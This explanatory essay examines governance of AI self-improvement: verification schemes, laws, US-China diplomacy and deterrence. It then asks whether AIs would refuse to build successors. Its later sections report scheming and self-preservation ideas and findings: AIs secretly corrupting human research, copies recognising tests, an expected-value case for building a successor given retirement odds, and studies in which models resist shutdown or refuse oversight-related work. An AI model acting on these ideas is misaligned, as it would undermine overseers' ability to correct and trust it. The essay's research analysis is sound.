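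The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Even inspectors might have struggled to detect the programme, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

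The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did much better. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other. The Soviet factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned one, so the American inspectors X-rayed containers leaving it. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew, also complaining that China had never been bound by the treaty.

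| | Profit forgone | Detecting a breach | Who had to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium | Little | Fairly easy, since researchers publish | University laboratories in several countries | Held for seven months, until rules replaced it |
| Human cloning | Little | Hard before a birth, easier afterwards | Any well-equipped clinic | No confirmed case |
| Biological weapons | None | Very hard | Every state | The Soviet Union cheated for years |
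| Intermediate-range missiles | None | Easy with inspectors on site | Two states | Held for most of three decades |
| Self-improving AI | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Easy for large training runs, hard for use inside a company | A few frontier developers, with others months behind | |

The missile treaty is the most encouraging precedent, because AI also has few leading developers, and they depend on large machines that inspectors can find. But neither superpower earned money from its missiles, and both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A frontier developer that gave up automated research would lose much of what its investors have paid for.

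### What inspectors could count

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to see. A run on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs around 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Such a site is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company, and very few factories can make the chips.

It is much harder to see what a developer does with a finished model. A developer can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and design the next model in the afternoon, and both look like ordinary computing from outside. Small experiments are even harder to detect. Researchers may need only a few hundred chips to test an idea that makes training cheaper, and they can write the idea on a sheet of paper.

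The best-known verification scheme, meaning a way for each party to check that the others are keeping an agreement, deals with the large runs. Suppose two countries have agreed to train no model above a certain size. Under the scheme in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), they would proceed as follows:

1. Governments follow the most advanced chips from the factory to the buyer, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
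2. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the model changes, but it doesn't reveal the model.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model along the way.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
5. The developer has to show which training run each fingerprint came from.
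6. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the run to check that the recorded steps really lead from one saved copy to the next. A fingerprint that the developer can't explain is evidence of a secret run.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run uses 1% of a country's chips and leaves an identifiable trace on each, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. The scheme therefore works well against the largest runs but is likely to miss small experiments.

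Shavit's proposal also depends on chips that their owners can't tamper with, and he left much of that engineering to others. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to tell that a permitted new model was running on 20,000 chips, but not whether it was helping customers or building its successor. To find out, they would need to see the company's internal records and talk to its staff, much as the Americans needed X-rays at the missile factory.

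### Rules already in force

A few laws already cover developers' internal activities, but they mostly require paperwork. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments and report the most serious incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2026 rate.

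New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass both laws and SB 315 in Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of risk. According to Business Standard, it requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, test their models against attack, report serious incidents and keep their systems secure. But these duties mainly concern models on the European market. A recital exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might therefore argue that a model it kept for research was outside the rules.

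None of these laws limits how fast a model may improve itself or how much of the research may be done by AI. They do give the authorities documents to compare with a company's later conduct, though a careful lawyer can draft them with very little substance. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually follows.

No court can enforce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

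### What a law could add

In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked for government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The request was more limited than many of the letter's critics supposed. Someone who thinks the danger is still years away can sign it in order to have the tools ready before they are needed.

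Fist and Khan take a similar view in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain, but recommend steps that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. This seems sensible, because a government that waits for certainty may need the tools before it has them. For example, it would take years to design chips with built-in fingerprints and replace the chips already in use.

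Amodei has asked for progressively stronger measures. In June he proposed mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted an agency modelled on the one that regulates American aviation. In September he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that slowing down to gain even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

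His essay of 30 November contains five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI describe them in some detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
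- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier developer, with nearly the same access as employees.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model could not help to build later frontier models, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop developers from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, but proposes no values for the levels.

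The wait would affect self-improvement most directly, and far more than Anthropic's own 14 days would. Suppose again that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, and that the research for the next model would take 120 days with the new one. A 60-day wait would add 20 days, and a 90-day wait would add 30. If AI has cut the research to 30 days with the new model, staff could finish it in 45 days with the older one, before the wait is over, so the new model couldn't help with its immediate successor. Each model could still help with later ones, but the loop could not run faster than once every two or three months.

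Developers could try to avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. If the rule applied to any model at least 20% better than the one before, a developer could make two improvements of 15% each, about 32% in total, without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, as it is in Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company could at least enforce the wait with software that blocks capabilities teams from using the new model. After a coding agent twice broke a rule he had written in capitals, the engineer behind Tech Trenches concluded that only checks built into the code are binding.

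Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the audits would be effective, because a developer that wanted to mislead an auditor could write a report that looked adequate. He hopes that evaluators inside the companies will help, though he thinks they have not been given all the access they were promised. Amodei would give regulators the power to stop training as well as read reports about it. Whether they would dare to use that power against a company worth $2 trillion depends more on politicians than on the wording of the law.

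OpenAI's proposal of the same day, written by Altman and the company's president, Brockman, relies on the companies to limit how far superintelligent systems may surpass people. Developers would raise the limits in steps, and before each step they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. The first test would be whether people can still see and understand what a model is doing. UA.News notes that OpenAI does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

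OpenAI wants to measure ability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently. For example, suppose a model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. The perplexity is 4,096^(1/4) = 8 if its developer divides the sentence into four pieces, but 4,096^(1/6) = 4 if the developer divides it into six, although the prediction is equally good.

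A regulator could fix that by prescribing one text and one way of dividing it. A more serious weakness is that training a model to reason at length can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity could therefore fail to restrict the kind of progress that Epoch AI thinks caused the recent acceleration.

Some members of Congress want to go further than either company. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability for companies whose systems break the law (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). One advantage of a ban is that companies can't satisfy it by writing reports. But a law against "self-improving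 AI" would have to say which uses it covers, and a badly drafted one might ban coding tools or have no effect.

### Rules written by the companies

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the charge in 2025. Critics found new support for it in the October 2026 leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. Diario TI reports that the draft would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei proposed in his November essay that states be allowed to set stricter rules. One of Anthropic's lobbyists then promised to revise the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks the company lobbies for much weaker oversight than Amodei's essays suggest.

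The draft bill is a good reason to judge Anthropic by the laws it lobbies for. In June, Anthropic had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should not override state laws without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Whether the leaked draft met that condition depends on how strong its rules were.

But the five principles themselves would be an odd way to keep competitors out. Capture usually works by imposing costs that a large company can afford and a small one can't, and these rules would exempt small companies. The wait would also hurt the leader most, because it would be holding back the best model while others caught up. Amodei does not ask for protection from lawsuits in return, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that capture usually happens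 slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

The companies could agree among themselves to slow down, without a law. American antitrust law makes this risky, because it treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products much like an agreement to fix prices. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

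Antitrust law is a real obstacle to developers agreeing privately on a pace, but Congress can remove it by exempting certain kinds of agreement. Companies may also legally lobby together for a law that slows them all, even if it would reduce competition, so antitrust law gives them no reason to oppose a public rule. They can still agree on some safety standards, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants them to do so while Congress deliberates.

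### A limit that China would also have to keep

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can protect its lead by keeping advanced chips from China and preventing the theft of models. He puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at times. In the earlier example, the wait delays an American developer by 20 to 30 days for each model. If Chinese developers had no delay, they would close a seven-month gap in seven to ten generations of models, which would take about three or four years at four to five months a generation. The law would leave time to negotiate an agreement with China, but it would not remove the need for one.

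The chip controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in other countries. China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is developing its own. Verification works best when a few known factories make all the chips, so foreign inspectors would need more access to China's factories as China makes more of its own chips. China also has little reason to accept a slowdown that is meant to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

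Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, have drafted a treaty for both countries to lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a limit far below what frontier models use. Runs above 10^22 would need monitoring, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit but would struggle to exceed the upper one.

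These limits would weaken as researchers found better methods. If training became twice as efficient every year, in three years 10^24 operations would achieve what 8 × 10^24 do today. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer. Small experiments are hard to detect, so enforcing this ban would depend partly on whistleblowers and intelligence services. A country could probably hide some of this research, as the Soviet Union hid a much larger weapons programme. But it would be hard to turn the ideas into a frontier model without many chips, so the limits on training and the ban on research would reinforce each other to some extent.

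In 2023 OpenAI's leaders thought that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, in *Governance of superintelligence*). One reason they gave was that the cost of building it was falling each year. Falling costs are a strong argument against relying on a treaty forever, but a weaker one against a ten-year treaty while the most capable models still need enormous data centres. The MIRI researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposed agreement.

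China and the United States have so far agreed to much less. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. The White House gave no date for the channel to open, and InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, noted that the two sides had not specified which incidents it would cover or what information they would share.

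The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account, that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The next round of the two countries' AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News (2026).

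In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. This would give them the beginnings of a way to exchange sensitive information about AI, which any treaty on self-improvement would need. But a government can report an escaped agent without disclosing anything about how its companies build the next model. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that present relations allow.

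Trump's position is unclear. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both want regulations. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would seem to include a treaty with inspectors.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that can't agree might still restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which saw another about to gain superintelligence would fear for its survival and sabotage the project. It might start with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then escalate to bombing data centres. Since every major power could do this, none could expect to win a race outright. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper proposes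 measures such as stating in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

The idea doesn't require trust or a treaty, and it gives governments a reason to let others see that they are not building a closed loop. But the threat works only if the attacker can find the project in time. Suppose a government gains 10 if its project succeeds and loses 10 if others destroy it. The threat deters the government only if the chance of destruction is above 50%. If an attacker would notice three in five projects and destroy four in five of those it noticed, the chance of destruction would be 48%, slightly too low to deter the government.

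Deterrence is easier with nuclear weapons than with AI, because a government will almost certainly notice a missile attack, whereas a developer can let AI take over its research gradually and without building anything new. A government deciding whether to attack a developer therefore has to rely on spies and guesswork. Waiting for clear evidence may leave it too late to act, but attacking sooner risks bombing a data centre that was only serving customers.

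## Would an AI itself refuse to build a better AI?

Laws, treaties and threats are meant to restrain people, but if AI does the building, its own goals may matter too. The forum commenter who doubted that anyone would want a superhuman rival was thinking of dictators and armies. An AI about to build something smarter than itself faces much the same danger, so it might refuse.

In this debate, saying that an AI "wants" or "fears" something means only that it acts as if it had a goal and avoided whatever would defeat that goal, whether or not it has feelings.

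### The drive to improve

Most writers on AI risk expect a capable AI to build a better one. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will try to improve itself, whatever its goal, because the benefits of an improvement last. Suppose a chess program can stop playing for a month to rewrite itself and will then win 10% more games every month. It makes up for the lost month after ten months, and every month after that is a gain. The same reasoning applies to a program that designs medicines or makes paper clips.

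Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He doubts that counteracting them would work for long. In a talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build other programs to do the forbidden work.

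An AI averse only to changing its own code could still look for other ways to increase its abilities. It would have no reason to do so if it were averse to any increase in its abilities. Training such a broad aversion reliably is difficult, and is another version of the alignment problem.

The standard view appears more recently in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says that AIs will probably improve themselves once they can, because being smarter helps with almost anything. It adds that present systems can't freely remake themselves, because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons.

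Omohundro also argued that if a system makes a change that subtly alters its goals, it may behave badly, by its original standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely and work out exactly what their goals were before they changed anything. He treated this as a precaution on the way to self-improvement, but a system that can't make sure its goals will survive might not improve itself at all.

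### The same argument, one step later

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, develops this possibility. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the usual case for fearing advanced AI and applies it to an AI that is thinking of building a better one:

1. A system can be very capable and have almost any goal, so greater ability doesn't guarantee a goal its maker would like.
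2. Whatever its goal, a capable system has a use for resources and a reason to stay in operation. It may therefore come into conflict with its maker.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that a more capable system will share its maker's goals.
4. None of this depends on whether the maker is a person or a machine.
5. So an AI that can't align its successor has the same reason not to build it that people have.

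In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The new AI becomes a rival to the first. It starts taking apart the computers the first AI runs on, and it fights back when the first AI tries to switch it off.

An obvious reply is that the AI could give its successor the same goal it has. Salib considers two ways of doing this. The AI could copy the formula that scored it during training. But if the formula counts only the paper clips that a system makes itself, the successor will be rewarded only for its own paper clips, and the two will compete for the same steel. The AI could instead have both systems share a single score, so that both gain from every paper clip. Then they can't compete for the score, but the successor may still learn to care about something else.

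Researchers call this second problem goal misgeneralisation, because the system learns to pursue something that only correlated with what training rewarded. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI in a virtual world earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

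An AI that earned its rewards by bending wire into paper clips might similarly have learned to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same rewards, the successor could learn to value casting metal instead, which makes more paper clips but is useless to an AI that values bending. To pass on its real goal, the AI would have to find that goal among billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else can interpret.

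The argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI can improve itself without risk. If people can't align a system more capable than themselves, it would be odd to assume that a machine of about human ability can. But like the human version, the argument shows only that self-improvement is risky, not that the AI should refuse to take the risk.

### Which ability comes first

Salib accepts that some AIs would still build a better AI. An AI has reason to refuse only if it recognises the risk and cannot yet align its successors. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved system. Some of the six possible orders lead to the same result.

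| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk, then the other two in either order | Holds back until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Improving, recognising, aligning | Improves itself, then stops when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising | Improves itself without a pause | High |
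| Aligning, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks AI will most probably recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align its successors last. To see the danger, a system only has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be good at AI research. Aligning the result is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that also has the right goals. Most people can follow the plot of a film about dangerous machines, but few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

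This implies that progress should level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before AIs did.

Salib is probably right that recognising the danger is easier than improving AI. He reports that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, even as it applied to an AI building another AI. But understanding the danger has not stopped developers. Hubinger can explain it better than GPT-4 could, and he works at a company that builds frontier models. An AI that understands the danger might therefore build a better AI anyway.

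An AI also probably doesn't need to know anything about its own goals to improve AI. AlphaEvolve helped speed up Gemini's training, and a system can do such work without considering whether its successor will share its values. Salib excludes such tools from his argument because they are not *self*-improving in his sense, though he calls them a serious danger. That exclusion is fair in a reply to Omohundro, whose argument is also about systems with goals. But most of the AI research that AI did in 2026 was closer to AlphaEvolve's work than to a machine's decision about its own future.

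### Improvements that leave the goal alone

An AI might avoid the problem by altering itself instead of building another system. Alan Rozenshtein raised this possibility with Salib in the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024). He pointed out that an employer has to worry about whether his staff share his aims, but nobody has that worry about himself.

Salib replied that further training can change a system's goals just as training a new system can. An AI that retrains itself might start out making paper clips and end up tampering with its own score. Its decision to retrain therefore depends on whether the later system will pursue its present goal, not on whether it would still be the same AI. A parent would similarly hesitate to take a drug that made people cleverer but sometimes stopped them loving their children.

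The AI could keep a backup and proceed in small steps. A backup is not much use by itself, because a system whose goals had changed would not try to restore the old ones. It would do better to alter a copy, keep the copy confined and test it before giving it any power. But the copy might behave differently if it recognised the test, which is a problem developers already have with their models.

An AI could improve without training, by running on faster chips or running many exact copies of itself. Salib objects that copies may compete if each cares only about what it achieves itself, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. He accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but expects it to be limited. The AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and even a human mind that ran at enormous speed would probably develop different priorities.

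These replies are weaker. An AI doesn't need a factory if it can rent or steal computing power. Copies don't have to compete if their goal is to get a problem solved, whoever solves it. The nine copies of Claude in Anthropic's safety trial, for example, pursued a common research question. If an AI ran ten times as fast with its goals unchanged, it could do ten years of thinking in one and spend some of those years working out how to align a successor. So even if Salib is right about training, his argument doesn't cover a good deal of self-improvement.

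Critics add that some goals should be easier to pass on than others. An AI that cares about human welfare has more reason to wait than one that wants only paper clips, because welfare is complicated and easy to get wrong, while a paper clip AI can check its successor by counting paper clips. If so, fear of a successor would hold back the AIs we would most like to see improve and do little to stop those with simpler goals.

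For systems trained as they are now, the objection is weaker than it looks. Nobody writes down a model's goals in a form the model could copy, and Salib doubts that they would look as tidy as "bend metal" if we could read them. A goal that sounds simple may be just as hard to find among the weights as a complicated one. But the objection would become stronger if an AI found a way to build systems with explicit goals. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to make their goals explicit for this reason.

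### How sure would the AI have to be?

Salib mostly writes as if an AI either can align its successor or can't. In practice, it might have a method that works some of the time. Suppose the AI can achieve 1 unit of its goal without a successor. A successor that shares the goal would achieve G units, and one that doesn't would achieve none and push the AI aside. If q is the chance that the successor shares the goal, the expected value of building it is qG units, so the AI should build when q is above 1/G.

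If the successor would be ten times as effective, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify building it. The AI would want a higher chance if a hostile successor would actively undo its work. If that outcome counts as a loss of 10 and q is the chance of success, the value of building is 10q − 10(1 − q), which exceeds 1, the value of not building, only when q is above 55%. So whether an AI refuses might depend on how cautious it is, as with human developers.

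An AI may also have little to lose by building a successor. Developers retire old models when they have better ones, and an AI that expects this can't count on achieving its 1 unit. If the chance of retirement is 90%, abstaining is worth only 0.1, and with G at 10 and no extra loss from a hostile successor, the AI should build whenever q is above 1%. Salib argues that AIs have a reason to obstruct human research because developers will probably stop running obsolete models, but this is just as good a reason for an AI to take a chance on a successor of its own.

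The AI might also solve alignment before people do. Salib argues that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon as well, so the orders that look most dangerous in the table would occur mainly in a safe world. This argument depends on what is easy for an AI also being easy for people, but an AI might be able to run thousands of experiments on copies of itself in the time a human team needs for one. The AI would also be solving a different problem, because a method that preserves its goals protects people only if those goals were already good. In the podcast, Salib concedes that an AI only slightly smarter than people might solve alignment faster than they do.

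### Other AIs, and people who give orders

Even if every AI preferred that nobody build a successor, each might fear that another would build one first. Salib thinks AIs could escape such a race more easily than companies or countries can. They might check each other's intentions by sharing their code. Exact copies could predict each other. And at first very few AIs, perhaps only one, would be able to improve themselves.

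The idea of showing code fits badly with the rest of Salib's argument, as he notes in passing. If an AI can't read its own goals well enough to pass them on, other AIs can't read them well enough to trust it. It is more plausible that copies of an AI could predict each other, and OpenAI's agents did coordinate when they attacked Hugging Face. But those agents came from one developer and cooperated on a task they were already pursuing, which is weak evidence that models from OpenAI, Google and a Chinese company could agree to leave an advantage unused. Conflict may even give an AI a reason to change its goals on purpose. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of a system that adopts a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and lets its enemies know in order to deter them.

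Salib also suggests that AIs might prevent *people* from building better AI by corrupting their data, planting bugs in their code or producing false results that misdirect their research. This might save humanity from superintelligence. But AIs that could secretly control the pace of human research would already be beyond human control, and people would have to hope that the AIs had no more harmful goals.

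The most practical objection is that developers don't need an AI to want to build a better one. When a developer tells a model to improve the next one, the model's reasons matter only if it refuses, and the developer can then retrain it or use a different model. If nine models in ten refused, the developer would use the tenth, and its successors would probably be more like it than like the other nine.

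Anthropic's acceleration since Salib posted the first version of his paper in May 2023 fits this objection, if METR is right that AI caused most of it. It suggests that obedient AIs can advance self-improvement a long way before their own wishes affect it. It doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which was about AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve, and some people would deny that the models had reached human ability.

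### What models do when researchers ask

There is a little evidence on how models behave when their work would change another model or themselves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model played a research assistant at a frontier developer. Another model wrote the user's messages and made up the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant had to monitor, change or improve an AI, in some versions itself, and could do the work badly on purpose.

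The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some cases, but all those that people checked were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help, far more than the other two models did. They sometimes stated that an AI should not take part in its own training, and that such work needed proper human approval and oversight.

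The details of these refusals don't fit well with the reluctance that Salib predicted. The two models refused most often when the research would change a model's values or make it less inclined to preserve itself. They were more willing to do ordinary work such as making a model better at mathematics, although Salib's argument implies that an AI should fear a more capable successor. Telling the assistant that it was the model under study didn't change how often it refused overall. The appeal to human oversight sounds more like something Anthropic would train a model to say than like an AI's attempt to protect its goals from a successor.

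Models did not always keep refusing, either. In versions where the assistant worked alone, an automatic message told it to continue if it stopped, and after two or three of these messages a model sometimes did the task. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. In 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test.

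Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked more directly about successors. They took five models with public weights and gave each extra training on short dialogues about what the word "I" means for a language model. Different versions learned to think of themselves as their weights, a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes and recommended no actions. The researchers then gave the models hypothetical choices.

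In one scenario, a model has developed a far more capable successor and is about to retire. It can make the successor a continuation of itself, have it take orders from its predecessor, or have it follow the human operator. Models without the extra training chose to have the successor follow the operator 96% of the time. The versions that identified with a family, a goal or a set of preferences did so only 41–46% of the time, and made the successor a continuation of themselves 43–48% of the time.

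Another scenario tested whether the models would agree to be shut down and replaced. A system that guarded its goals should prefer an identical replacement to an unrelated one. The original models did the opposite, accepting the unrelated model 58% of the time and the identical one 47%. After being trained to identify with their preferences, they accepted the unrelated model 13% of the time and the identical one 84%. So the concern for continuity that Omohundro and Salib both rely on was missing at first and appeared after a small amount of training that never mentioned it.

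These results come from forced choices in hypothetical scenarios, with a single training run for each version, and no model built or replaced anything. The answers also depended on the options offered. When Hao and Ho removed the option of following the operator and asked whether a successor should have the model's preferences or different ones, the same original models kept their own about 98% of the time. The successor scenarios also stipulated that whatever the model chose would work, which assumes away the difficulty central to Salib's argument, and none of them let the model decline to build a successor. To test Salib's claim, researchers would have to offer that option to a model that had goals it cared about and no reliable way to pass them on.
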